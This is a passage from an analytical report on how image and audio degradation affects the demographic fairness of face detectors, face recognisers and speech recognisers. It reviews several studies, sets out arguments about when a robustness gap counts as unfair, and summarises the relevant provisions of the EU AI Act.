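Dooley and colleagues took 66,662 images from four collections: Adience, Casual Conversations, MIAP and UTKFace. They used at most 1,500 images for any combination of labels so that the largest groups would not dominate. They then made 75 altered copies of each image with ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 corruptions at five severities, for a total of 5,066,312 images including the originals.

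| Family | Corruptions | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, sensor noise, data errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Outdoor cameras |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Low resolution, small files |

Three of the six detectors were commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the other three (MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face) came from academic researchers. The tests date from July 2021, so they are a poor guide to what the companies sell today. The experiment cost about $17,500, mostly in fees to the three companies.

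The commercial detectors were more stable overall, although MogFace beat all three on UTKFace. Zoom blur degraded every detector the most on Casual Conversations and MIAP. On Adience, noise degraded five of the six detectors the most.

### The clean output as the answer key

None of the four datasets included ground-truth boxes around the faces, so Dooley and colleagues treated each detector's output on the clean image as correct and measured how much its output on the altered copy differed.

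The researchers compared two boxes by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover together. This overlap ranges from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. A box counted as a match if its overlap reached a cutoff. The researchers averaged the results over ten cutoffs, from 0.5 to 0.95, into a score called average precision, which falls when boxes disappear and when new ones appear.

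The score also falls when the detector still finds the face but its box moves. Suppose a picture contains one face, and noise shifts the detector's square box, 100 pixels wide, sideways by 10 pixels. The overlap is 90/110, or 0.82, which passes seven of the ten cutoffs, so the picture scores 0.7.

This method measures stability, not accuracy. The table compares it with scoring against the real position of the face.

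| Clean image | Altered image | Scored against the clean output | Scored against the real face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the face | Finds it | Correct | Correct |
| Detector finds the face | Misses it | Error | Error |
| Detector misses the face | Misses it | No error | Error |
| Detector misses the face | Finds it | Error | Correct |
| Detector boxes a lampshade | Boxes the lampshade | Correct | Error |

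Measuring robustness against a detector's own output on clean images would rate a detector that never finds a face as perfectly stable. It can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 faces in group A and 80 of 100 in group B, and blur makes it lose 10 in each group. The miss rate rises by 10 points for both, so there is a 15-point gap on clean images and no robustness gap. Measured against the clean output, however, the detector loses 10.5% of A's faces (10 of 95) and 12.5% of B's (10 of 80). This hides the 15-point gap and shows a small robustness gap that does not exist.

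The error can also be in the opposite direction. The 20 faces in group B that the detector missed at the start are probably the hardest ones, and excluding them means the detector has to stay stable only on B's easier faces.

Dooley and colleagues argue that the method isolates the effect of the corruption and makes systems easier to compare. That is reasonable for their question, but a buyer also needs to know how many faces the detector misses before any corruption is added. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) measured this against ground-truth face boxes in *WIDER-FAIR*. They labeled perceived ethnicity and sex in 16,256 images from WIDER FACE, a standard face detection benchmark, and trained a detector on them. Even without added corruption, the detector performed notably worse on Black people's faces. White people make up about 71% of the set, and one person assigned all the labels,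 so the size of the gap may not carry over to other detectors.

### Men, older people and darker skin

Across the 24 combinations of six detectors and four collections, the corruptions changed the output more for masculine-presenting people in 19 and more for feminine-presenting people in four, with no difference in one. All six detectors processed the same pictures, so the 24 results are not independent and amount to evidence from four collections. With every detector, the difference between the two groups was smallest on UTKFace.

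Dooley and colleagues call this result surprising, because earlier audits of face recognition had found more errors for women. They guess that head size plays a role, since hair is one marker of gender and a feminine-presenting person's whole head may take up more of the picture. They had no data on head size and did not test this.

The scoring method is one possible explanation. If detectors draw larger boxes around people with more hair, the same shift lowers those people's scores less. A 10-pixel shift leaves a 200-pixel-wide box with an overlap of 0.90, which passes nine cutoffs instead of seven. A tester could check this by comparing men and women whose boxes are the same size.

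Other studies of face detection disagree about gender. Moussi and colleagues cite one that found detectors do better on women and another that found they do better on men. The studies they cite agree, however, that detectors do worse on dark-skinned people.

Age gave the most consistent result. The oldest group was less stable than the middle-aged group with every detector on every collection. The difference was largest on MIAP, which contains natural scenes, sometimes with several faces. Part of this difference may come from sex. Of the older people in MIAP with a gender label, 78% (748 of 957) are masculine-presenting, while the middle-aged people are evenly split. If detectors are less stable on men, a mostly male group will appear less stable regardless of age.

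Only Casual Conversations has labels for skin type and lighting. All six detectors were less stable on people with darker skin (types IV to VI on the Fitzpatrick scale) than on people with lighter skin (types I to III). The difference was largest among young people, particularly men aged 19 to 45.

### Why the skin-type difference vanishes in dim light

Five of the six detectors were less stable on dimly lit images than on bright ones, but the difference between skin types fell to zero in dim light.

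| Lighting | Images of people with darker skin | Images of people with lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 7,479 | 7,641 |
| Dim | 4,291 | 2,033 |

About 36% of the images of darker-skinned people are dim, compared with 21% for lighter-skinned people, so some of the overall difference between skin types is due to lighting. Lighting cannot account for all of it, because the difference remained among the bright images.

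One possible explanation is that detectors struggle with darker skin because it reflects less light, so lighter-skinned people lose their advantage in a dim room. Dooley and colleagues also suspect brightness, and note that photography has long favoured light skin.

The scoring method is another possible explanation. Detectors may already miss many darker faces in dim images before any corruption is added. The score would then leave out those faces, and the remaining ones are easier to detect. Only a test against the true position of each face could distinguish between these explanations.

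Dooley and colleagues also report that differences between age groups disappear in dim light, but they have little data to support this. Only 405 of the dim images show people over 65, and 48 of those show darker-skinned men.

### Searching a gallery with degraded faces

Police often have a poor picture of an unknown person and search for a match in a gallery of known people. Cuellar and colleagues simulated such a search with synthetic faces.

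1. They generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, a face generator.
2. They labelled race and gender with FairFace, a classifier, and removed young children and unsuitable images, which left 44,438 faces.
3. They drew 167 faces for the gallery, matching the racial and gender mix of the US population.
4. They drew 167 search images, or probes. Of these, 83 showed people in the gallery and 84 showed people who were not in it.
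5. They degraded the probes and compared each one with the whole gallery using ArcFace, an openly available recogniser. Every gallery face above the similarity threshold that its developers recommend counted as a match.

They repeated the procedure 256 times, changing one property of the probes at a time.

| Property | How they changed it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Multiply every pixel value by α | 0.25 to 4 |
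| Brightness | Add β to every pixel value | 0 to 100 |
| Motion blur | Average each pixel with its neighbours along a horizontal line | Strength 0 to 100 |
| Pose | Turn the head with the face generator | Five steps each way |
| Resolution | Shrink the image, then enlarge it again | Down to 1% of its original size |

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the formula for contrast and brightness is:

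New value = min(255, |α × old value + β|)

The brightness setting only brightens images, so the test simulates a badly lit face only by lowering contrast. At α = 0.25, this cuts every pixel to a quarter of its value.

False matches (false positives) were most common near the original image quality and became rarer as the image got worse, while missed matches (false negatives) became more common. Blur and low resolution increased missed matches the most, and contrast and brightness had less effect. The highest rate of missed matches was about 20 times the highest rate of false matches.

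Both trends follow from the fixed threshold. A recogniser turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Blur lowers the probe's score against every face in the gallery, including the right one, so fewer pairs reach the threshold, whether or not they show the same person.

As the images got worse, the differences between groups shrank for false matches and grew for missed matches. Black people, especially Black women, generally had the most false matches, and white men often had the fewest. Asian and Black women generally had the most missed matches. In this report's terms, the robustness gap is negative for false matches and positive for missed matches.

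When hardly any pair reaches the threshold, every group's false match rate is close to zero, and so are the differences between groups. The shrinking gap in false matches is therefore not evidence of fairer treatment.

In their published discussion, Cuellar and colleagues wrongly say that both kinds of error increase with degradation, which contradicts their own finding that false matches peak near clean quality. They also warn that low contrast and high brightness can produce many false matches, so this pattern may not hold equally for every kind of degradation.

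### Limits of the synthetic search

The probes are altered copies of the gallery images. Before degradation, each probe is identical to its gallery image, so every group starts with no missed matches. (The pose test is a slight exception, because the editing software changes even a face it does not turn.) In a real search, the two photos come from different days, with different expressions, hair and cameras. The test leaves out this variation, which may affect some groups more than others.

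Cuellar and colleagues suggest their results are a lower bound on the recogniser's performance, because they forced it to process images in which the software could not find a face. But using copies of the same photo raises the measured performance, so the results may well be too optimistic.

The race and gender labels come from FairFace, and the analysis assumes that the labels are correct. Random labeling errors would shrink the measured gaps. The researchers also merged FairFace's "Asian" and "Indian" categories, which hides any difference between them.

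Only 2,298 of the faces in the pool, about 5%, are Black. If the gallery follows the US share of about 12%, it has around 20 Black faces, half of them women. Each round then includes only about five searches for Black women who are in the gallery. Repeating the procedure 256 times makes the average more precise but reuses the same small pool. The confidence intervals also cannot show whether another face generator would have given a different result.

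The gallery is also tiny. If each comparison with a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, a search through 167 faces produces a false match about 0.17% of the time, while a search through a million faces produces ten on average. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions, but the error rates they cite for that comparison come from tests on high-quality images and do not support a claim about blurred ones.

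### When the threshold changes with image quality

A police force that gets no matches from a blurred picture may lower the threshold or ask for the ten closest faces. Either step brings back false matches that the original threshold would have excluded.

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested eight face recognisers, including a commercial system that forensic laboratories use, on images of 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. Each person appeared in passport photos, edited everyday scenes, degraded CCTV stills and simulated video. The study reset the match threshold for each type of image so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people produced a false match.

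On passport photos, the groups barely differed. On CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches, and European faces had almost none. The edited scenes, which were not degraded, already showed large differences. With the commercial system, Afro-Caribbean faces had 3.7 times the average rate on the edited scenes and 3.4 times on CCTV stills. Large differences therefore remained after degradation when the threshold was reset, but they shrank under Cuellar and colleagues' fixed threshold. A tester has to decide how the threshold will be set in use and test the system that way.

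If a generator draws some groups with less variety, recognisers will produce more false matches among them. With one generator, Geradts had to remove 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, against 26% of the Northern European ones. Switching to another generator roughly halved the differences between groups in a related measure. The study therefore repeated the test on real photos from two collections, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) and Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). The table gives each group's false match rate divided by the average, across six recognisers.

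| Group | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the fewest false matches in both collections. Black faces had fewer than average in one collection and far more than average in the other, so the choice of photos matters as much for this group as the choice of recogniser.

Degrading real photos changed the gaps only slightly. On undegraded photos from the FairFace collection, the group with the most false matches had a false match rate 2.8 to 3.6 times that of the group with the fewest, depending on the recogniser. After the photos were degraded to CCTV quality, the range was 3.2 to 3.9. Most of the gap on real faces was therefore present before degradation, and only a small part of it is a robustness gap.

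The differences affect evidence in court. Forensic laboratories increasingly report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a similarity score is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. A laboratory that converts scores to ratios in the same way for everyone overstates the evidence against people from groups whose members tend to get high scores with one another. On degraded images, the overstatement was about five times as large for the most affected group as for the least affected. The newest recogniser was the most accurate on CCTV stills but had the largest spread between groups on video.

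The minimum face size set in face detection software can hide differences between groups. At the default minimum, the commercial system failed on 22% of the images, mostly small faces from CCTV and video. Lowering the minimum cut this to 3.3%. A tester who drops the failures would leave out many of the images on which the groups differ.

### Why the two studies disagree about men and women

Dooley and colleagues measured how much a face detector's boxes changed when the images were degraded, and found less stable results for men. Cuellar and colleagues counted a face recogniser's false and missed matches, and found more errors for women. The findings are compatible because detection requires distinguishing a face from its background, while recognition requires distinguishing one person's face from another's.

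The same feature can help with detection and hurt recognition. Long hair, for example, may make a head easier to find, but it covers part of the face used for recognition. The studies also used different pictures. Dooley and colleagues used real photographs, while Cuellar and colleagues used synthetic portraits. Synthetic faces don't fully explain the higher recognition error for women, because Geradts found that women had 1.7 to 2.7 times the false match rate of men on the real photos in BFW.

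Detection and recognition errors combine in a complete system, because the recogniser can only match faces that the detector has found. Suppose that in blurred video the detector misses 6% of men and 4% of women, and the recogniser then misses 10% of the remaining men and 15% of the remaining women. The whole system misses 15.4% of men and 18.4% of women. Testing only the detector would wrongly suggest that the system performs worse for men. Cuellar and colleagues switched off the step that rejects images without a detectable face, so their results do not show this combined effect.

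### Brightness as a cause

Poor lighting could explain part of the gap between groups if some groups' photos are more often too dark or too bright. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, using police mugshots of 2,798 white women and 5,929 African American women. They left out men to avoid complications from facial hair.

Across all the photos, pairs showing the same white woman got lower similarity scores than pairs showing the same African American woman, so white women would have more missed matches. The two groups' scores were about 0.52 standard deviations apart (d′). The researchers measured skin brightness in each photo and kept only pairs that met a lighting condition.

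| Condition | Pairs per group | d′ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two photos have almost the same median brightness | 1,000 | 0.28 | −47% |
| Neither photo has one dominant brightness level, and at least one has a wide mix | 3,000 | 0.22 | −58% |
| A white woman's two photos have a similar mix of brightness to an African American woman's | 1,000 | 0.36 | −31% |

Average scores rose for both groups under all three conditions, and rose more for white women. Many of the poor photos of white women were overexposed, with large areas of skin close to pure white and little detail left for the recogniser.

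This is good evidence that lighting contributes to the gap, but it does not prove that lighting alone caused the improvement, because the researchers selected photos instead of altering them. Two mugshots with the same brightness may come from the same police station or from around the same date, which would make them more alike in other ways. The largest improvements come from small subsets, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for them or comparison with random subsets of the same size. Between 42% and 69% of the gap remained.

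This gap is the reverse of the one Cuellar and colleagues found, where Black women had more missed matches than most other groups. The mugshots are real pairs of photos taken under fairly controlled light, while the synthetic probes are degraded copies of one image. Bad lighting probably affects different groups depending on whether the camera setting is too bright or too dark for their skin.

The same perturbation can also affect groups differently because of differences in brightness. Among the mugshots with one dominant brightness level, the typical skin value was 196 for white women and 118 for African American women. Raising the contrast with α = 1.5 would push 196 past the limit of 255 and erase detail, while 118 would become 177 and keep it. Halving the brightness would bring the darker value much closer to black. Lighting tests should therefore cover both brighter and darker conditions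 and report how much detail each group's faces lose.

### Image frequency as a cause

Low frequencies in an image carry broad shapes and gradual changes in shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as eyelashes and skin texture. Blur and low resolution remove mostly high frequencies, so if a recogniser relies on fine detail more for one group than for another, blur should reduce its accuracy more for that group.

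In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) measured which image frequencies face recognisers rely on. They removed one narrow band of frequencies from both photos in a pair and recorded how much the similarity score changed. A large change meant the band was important. They did this for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces with seven recognisers, five of which they trained.

Low frequencies mattered most for every group. Compared with the other groups, African faces depended more on low frequencies and less on high ones with most recognisers, and Asian faces depended more on high frequencies. With AdaFace, however, high frequencies mattered more for African faces than for the others.

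The researchers also trained recognisers on data that left out one of the groups. Leaving out African faces lowered accuracy on them from 92.9% to 80.3% and made the recogniser rely even more on low frequencies for those faces. The frequency pattern therefore changes with the bias, although it could be a side effect of poor training rather than a cause of errors.

If the pattern caused robustness gaps, blur should do the most harm to Asian faces and relatively little to Black faces. Cuellar and colleagues' results fit this prediction for Asian faces but not for Black faces, because Asian and Black women both had high rates of missed matches. Neither study tests the prediction directly. Huber and colleagues did not blur any images or measure error rates after removing a band, and they acknowledge that a recogniser may behave unusually on images with a band missing. A direct test would remove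 the same band from every photo and compare the rise in missed matches between groups.

### Compression, low resolution and newer models

A barcode printed on an identity document may hold only about a kilobyte of image data. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compressed face photos to that size with a range of methods and compared groups by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches occur at the same rate. Most methods widened the gap between skin tones by at most 1.7 percentage points, but JPEG 2000, an older format, widened it by 3.4 to 5.0 points.

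JPEG 2000 multiplied the gap by 11 to 20, but the gap had started at under half a point. The researchers found no steady increase in errors from lighter to darker skin. At 512 bytes, the gaps between ethnic groups grew much larger with some methods, reaching 8 to 12 points with ordinary JPEG on one collection. The researchers' own method had the smallest gap at that size, so an independent test would be useful.

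Training on poor images does not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) describes recognisers that were more accurate on low-resolution faces when trained partly on such faces, but the inequality in false matches between four ethnic groups rose at some test resolutions and fell at others. Recent recognisers generally cope better with poor images. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), the performance of older recognisers fell sharply on blurred and low-resolution search photos, while newer ones kept high accuracy. A smaller drop for everyone leaves less room for a robustness gap, but each group's drop still needs to be measured.

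Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text, can compare faces. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked nine such models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two photos were to show the same person. They excluded one model that gave only two different scores. On a collection of web photos and video frames, white people had the highest equal error rate with five of the remaining eight models. On RFW, African faces had the highest rate with all eight.

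The most accurate model had an equal error rate of 5.1% on the first collection and 29.5% on RFW. Ovis1.5 had the most similar false match rates across demographic groups on RFW, but its equal error rate was 49%, about the same as random guessing. Its apparent fairness is the same ceiling effect that extreme noise produces in speech recognition.

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that also process sound and found smaller differences between groups on image and video tasks than on audio tasks. Neither of these studies of multimodal models degraded the pictures, so both measured gaps on clean images. Repeating them with blurred and badly lit copies of the same photos would show whether the models also have robustness gaps.

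## Deciding whether a gap is unfair

A robustness gap is a difference between measurements. Calling it unfair also takes a view of what people can expect from a system, and an argument that links this view to the numbers. The usual argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system should serve people about equally well in similar conditions.
2. The perturbation puts both groups in the same condition.
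3. The errors that the test counts matter to the people who bear them.
4. The developer could reasonably have avoided the difference.
5. A robustness gap above some tolerance is therefore unfair.

Each premise is open to objections. Some show that a real gap may not be unfair, and others show that a system with no robustness gap may still be unfair.

### Equal outcomes

Rajan and colleagues base the premise about equal service on equality of outcomes, the principle that everyone should end up with roughly the same wealth and income. For software, they interpret this to mean that everyone should get the same quality of service. Their example is a search engine, whose results depend on the query and generally not on the race, age or gender of the person typing.

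A search engine can ignore who is typing because the query contains only words, but a voice also carries the speaker's accent, sex and age. Lin and colleagues note that crude attempts to strip these out often make speech less useful. Developers of speech recognisers therefore have to compare results between groups, because ignoring who is speaking doesn't guarantee equal service.

This makes the premise a form of group fairness, which requires software to treat demographic groups similarly. Chen and colleagues list three common definitions.

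| Definition | What must be equal between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of favourable outcomes | A recogniser gets the same share of words right for men and women |
| Equal opportunity | Recall | A deepfake detector catches the same share of fakes of men and women |
| Equalised odds | Recall and false positive rate | It also flags the same share of real images of men and women |

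Herron and colleagues classify comparisons of word error rates as statistical parity. They recommend a stricter version, conditional statistical parity, which also holds constant circumstances such as background noise and text difficulty. The phrase "in similar conditions" in the first premise adds the same requirement.

Some definitions of fairness conflict, so a system may be unable to meet them all. Suppose a detector catches fewer fakes of men than of women, and the developer lowers its threshold for men until recall is equal for both groups. The detector will then usually flag more real images of men, so it may satisfy equal opportunity but fail equalised odds.

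The test also doesn't match the principle, because equality of outcomes concerns the level of service people get, while AequeVox compares changes in that level. Rajan and colleagues state both versions, one comparing the groups' error rates and one comparing how much their performance degrades. The two agree only if the groups have equal error rates on clean input. Otherwise, a system can pass the degradation test and still serve one group badly.

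The best defense of the degradation test is that it finds a problem a test in a quiet room would miss, and was never meant to replace that test. This is reasonable, but it means that passing the degradation test is not enough to show fairness. A verdict on fairness should consider the whole gap between groups in noise, because that is the difference people experience.

### When the same noise is not the same condition

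Testers apply the same filter, noise or makeup to everyone, but it may remove more information from one group's data, as telephone codecs do with women's speech. Lin and colleagues class this as technical bias, a design choice that looks neutral but has discriminatory effects. One could object that a test with such a codec is harder for women, so a larger rise in their errors is weak evidence about the recogniser.

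How strong this objection is depends on whether people encounter the condition in everyday life. Callers cannot choose the codec, so a bank that uses a speech recogniser on its phone line gives women worse service whether the codec or the recogniser is at fault. The unequal burden is then part of the unfairness, and the only open question is who should fix it. By contrast, if men rarely wear lipstick, a detector's failure on men with painted lips is little evidence of how well it serves men, though the failure does matter if forgers could use lipstick to evade detection.

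Groups may also meet bad conditions at different rates (people on low incomes may have noisier surroundings, for example), and a test that gives everyone the same noise leaves this out. For a system used partly in quiet and partly in noise, each group's average error is:

Average error = clean error + (share of use in noise × degradation)

The gap between groups A and B in this average has three parts:

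Gap in average error = clean gap + (average share of use in noise × robustness gap) + (B's share of use in noise − A's share) × average degradation

Suppose group A has an error rate of 5% on clean input, which rises by 5 points in noise, and 20% of its use is in noise. Group B has an error rate of 8% on clean input, which rises by 10 points in noise, and 40% of its use is in noise. The average error rates are 6% for A and 12% for B. Of the 6-point gap, 3 points come from the clean gap, 1.5 from the robustness gap, and 1.5 from B's greater exposure to noise.

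Software doesn't cause noisy housing or cheap phones, but its developer can still reduce the part of the gap that comes from them, because that part shrinks when average degradation falls. Making a recogniser more robust by the same amount for everyone therefore helps the more exposed group most, even though it leaves the robustness gap unchanged.

### Errors that do not matter, and harms that are not errors

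The errors a test counts may be harmless. AequeVox counts disagreements between two recognisers, and one of them may be right. In the face detection test by Dooley and colleagues, the score falls when a box shifts by a few pixels, which the person in the photograph may never notice. Before calling a gap in such a measure unfair, a tester needs to show that it leads to something people would mind.

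Lin and colleagues divide the material harms of speech systems into four kinds:

- **Worse service.** A voice assistant may be nearly useless to someone who stutters.
- **Lost opportunities.** Some employers score job interviews automatically, and commercial recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately.
- **Financial loss.** A voice changes with age or illness, so a bank that checks voices may lock a customer out.
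- **Physical danger.** Medical dictation produces more errors for accented speech, and these can include wrong drug names and doses.

The harm from a gap in word error rate can depend on how the system is used. A gap of 2 percentage points may be a small nuisance in a dictated shopping list but dangerous in a dictated prescription.

A test can also miss a harm. Many voice systems treat a long enough pause as the end of speech. Lin and colleagues point out that this cuts off people who pause in mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, even if the system would have recognised their words correctly. If the test uses complete recordings, each cut by hand, the word error rate for those speakers will look fine. Testing the whole product, including its end-of-speech detection, would reveal the problem.

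### The human baseline

If people also find one group harder to understand in noise, the noise may have destroyed information that no system could recover. To measure this human baseline, the tester gives people the same altered material as the system and calculates their robustness gap in the same way.

Excess gap = system's robustness gap − people's robustness gap

If noise raises a recogniser's errors by 12 points more for group B than for group A, and raises human listeners' errors by 5 points more, the excess gap is 7 points. For speech, listeners would write down what they hear, and each would hear a given sentence only once, either clean or altered. The listeners should include people who share each group's accent. For face recognition, viewers could judge whether two altered photos show the same person.

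The listening test by Rajan and colleagues used a single speaker, so it is not a baseline of this kind. They state that they assume a speaker's voice does not affect how much an alteration reduces comprehensibility. If that were true, the listeners' robustness gap would be zero and the recogniser's whole gap would be excess, but a human baseline is needed to test that assumption. Neither Dooley and colleagues nor Cuellar and colleagues compared the software with human viewers, so it is unknown how much of the gaps they found people would share.

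A human baseline can mislead because listeners understand familiar accents better, so their gap may reflect their own limits. Suppose listeners who rarely hear Korean accents have a gap of 9 points for Korean speakers, while listeners who hear them daily have a gap of 2. The right baseline is 2 points, because the experienced listeners' results show that the recordings contain enough information to get the gap that low. Using the average listener would make part of the recogniser's gap look unavoidable, even though it comes from a weakness that experienced listeners don't have.

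A task that humans fail at may still be possible, since recognisers sometimes beat human transcribers. Another system can serve as a second baseline. Dooley and colleagues conclude that for most commercial detectors, on each collection of photos, at least one academic detector was no more biased, although its developers had taken no steps to make it fair. A smaller gap in another system is good evidence that the gap is avoidable, provided that system is not simply less accurate for everyone. If every system has the gap, that is weaker evidence that it is unavoidable, because the systems may all have been trained on the same kind of data.

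Even when no developer could avoid a gap, the organisation deploying the system still has to decide whether to use it. The organisation can often change the conditions, for instance by supplying better microphones or adding light, or use a person instead. A human baseline therefore helps in deciding both whether the developer is at fault and who should act.

### Equality by making everyone worse off

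A gap can close because the system fails for everyone. In Dooley and colleagues' test, the difference between skin types disappeared in dim light, but dimming the lights would not help anyone. The levelling-down objection in philosophy is that, if equality is good in itself, harming the better-off group is an improvement in one respect even when it helps no one.

One reply is that people sometimes have an interest in how they fare relative to others. Job applicants compete, so if a speech recogniser transcribes one applicant's interview badly and another's well, the first is at a disadvantage. Equally poor transcripts would remove that disadvantage but lead to worse hiring decisions. This reply is weak when people do not compete. A driver who dictates an address gains nothing when the recogniser mishears another driver.

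A better response is to keep comparing groups, but to count a change that narrows a gap as an improvement only if the worst-served group's error does not rise. This rules out adding noise, or buying an inaccurate system because it is inaccurate for everyone. It still allows a developer to accept slightly more errors for the best-served group in exchange for far fewer errors for the worst-served group.

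### Who chooses the tolerance

The argument's conclusion depends on how large a gap is considered tolerable. That limit can't be determined by experiment, and a vendor who wants to pass can choose a generous one.

The choice of test conditions matters as much. Rajan and colleagues recommend testing the full range of alterations for safety-critical uses, but let other users leave out alterations that listeners rated hard to understand. Two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same recogniser by choosing different alterations and tolerances.

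Whether a gap counts as unfair depends on a chosen tolerance, but the verdict still has meaning because people can give good or bad reasons for that choice, as they can for a speed limit. A good reason starts from how the system is used. The tester converts the gap into the number of extra errors in a typical task and asks the people affected how many would matter.

### Captions for a meeting

Suppose a company wants live captions for its meetings. Group A are native speakers of the meeting language and group B are not. The company has set a tolerance of 3 points for the robustness gap. It tests three products on recordings of its own staff, with and without open-plan office noise. The figures are invented.

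| Product | A, quiet | B, quiet | A, noise | B, noise | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 9% | 18% | 6 |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 10% | 14% | 2 |

Wrong or missing words in the captions affect both the speakers, whose colleagues misread what they said, and deaf colleagues who rely on the captions. A person speaking at 150 words a minute says 1,500 words in ten minutes. In noise, product 1 gets 135 of these wrong for a speaker in group A and 270 for a speaker in group B.

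The company then checks whether each premise holds. All staff attend the same meetings, so they all have a claim to similar service. The office noise is real, and both groups work in it. The errors matter if they affect names, figures or the word "not", which the company can check by reading a sample. Product 3 has a gap of only 2 points in the same noise, so product 1's 6-point gap is avoidable and product 1 fails.

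Product 2 has no gap, but it gets 420 words wrong in ten minutes for everyone. Product 3 is the best choice. In ten minutes of noisy speech, it makes about 15 more errors than product 1 for group A and 60 fewer for group B. Its remaining gap in noise is 4 points, and the company can reduce the effects by providing headsets and letting speakers correct the transcript. Both remedies are cheap because caption errors are usually visible and people can correct them.

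### A police face search

A face search can make two kinds of error, which harm different people. A false match can lead the police to suspect an innocent person. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved, which harms the victim and the public but not the suspect the system failed to find.

This changes the argument's first premise, because the people in the gallery are not customers and get no service from the search. They can instead claim equal protection from wrongful suspicion. Suppose investigators search with photos of unknown people from two groups, A and B. Most false matches for a suspect from group B will be innocent people from group B.

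| Photo and threshold | False matches per 100 searches, A | False matches per 100 searches, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo, recommended threshold | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Blurred photo, recommended threshold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Blurred photo, lowered threshold | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The system would pass a test run only at the recommended threshold, because blur narrows the gap there from 4 to 1. But if officers lower the threshold for blurred photos, the gap grows to 20 and the search fails.

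Suppose that blur also raises missed matches from 5% to 30% for group A and from 5% to 50% for group B. In the captions example, a gap of 20 points would be enough to call the system unfair. Here it means that the police find fewer suspects from group B, which hardly wrongs those suspects. It may still be unfair to group B as a whole if most victims of these crimes also belong to group B, because those victims get less protection. At an office door that opens by face recognition, the same gap would lock out staff from group B more often than staff from group A, and we would judge it much as we did for captions.

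If people also confuse two faces in a blurred photo, the police have a reason not to search with that photo, and no excuse for a false match. A later check by an officer is a weak safeguard, because the software has already picked the gallery faces that look most like the suspect. Cuellar and colleagues cite a media investigation in which some officers treated results as definitive and called an unverified match a "100% match". They also cite the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people and counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications from face recognition, six of them involving wrongly accused Black people. Seven cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and they may also reflect whom the police search for most often, but they show that a single false match can lead to a wrongful accusation.

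A reasonable policy would fix the match threshold in advance, refuse photos below a minimum quality, and require independent evidence before an arrest. It should also tolerate a much smaller gap between groups in false matches than in caption errors, because a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, which is harder to correct than a transcript.

### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act applies its main rules on accuracy, robustness and bias to "high-risk" systems. Statewatch's *Annex I*, a copy of the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), includes systems that identify people remotely, such as police face searches, but excludes those that only confirm a claimed identity, such as those that unlock phones. The European Commission counts face or voice recognition that picks out selected people in media archives as remote identification too. Ordinary meeting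 captions fall outside the remote identification entry because they identify nobody, but a speech recogniser that helps assess job applicants could fall under the employment entry.

Four parts of the Act bear on robustness gaps:

- **Data.** The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, requires test data with appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups on whom the system will be used. The data must also take account of the setting of use.
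- **Instructions.** Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must list known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy or robustness. As a separate item, they must give performance for specific groups "when appropriate".
- **Robustness.** The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their environment, and does not mention demographic groups.
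- **Technical documentation.** The European Commission's text of Annex IV requires the degree of accuracy for specific groups on whom the system will be used.

None of these provisions expressly requires results for each group under degraded conditions, though together they arguably do. A provider that knows its face search will run on night-time camera footage needs test data that suit that setting and the people in it, and comparing results by group on those data is an obvious way to check for bias. Article 13 also requires the instructions to name foreseeable circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk, which could include a known robustness gap. But the Act does not specify which perturbations to test, how severe they should be, or how large a gap to tolerate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal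 challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

These rules do not yet apply to face searches. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers who follow official European standards will be presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published, and the others were still in development.

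Once these rules apply, police will not be allowed to base a decision that legally harms a person only on a face search of recorded footage, according to the copy of Article 26(10) on myctrl.tools. This limits the damage from a false match, but officers could still combine a false match with weak evidence.

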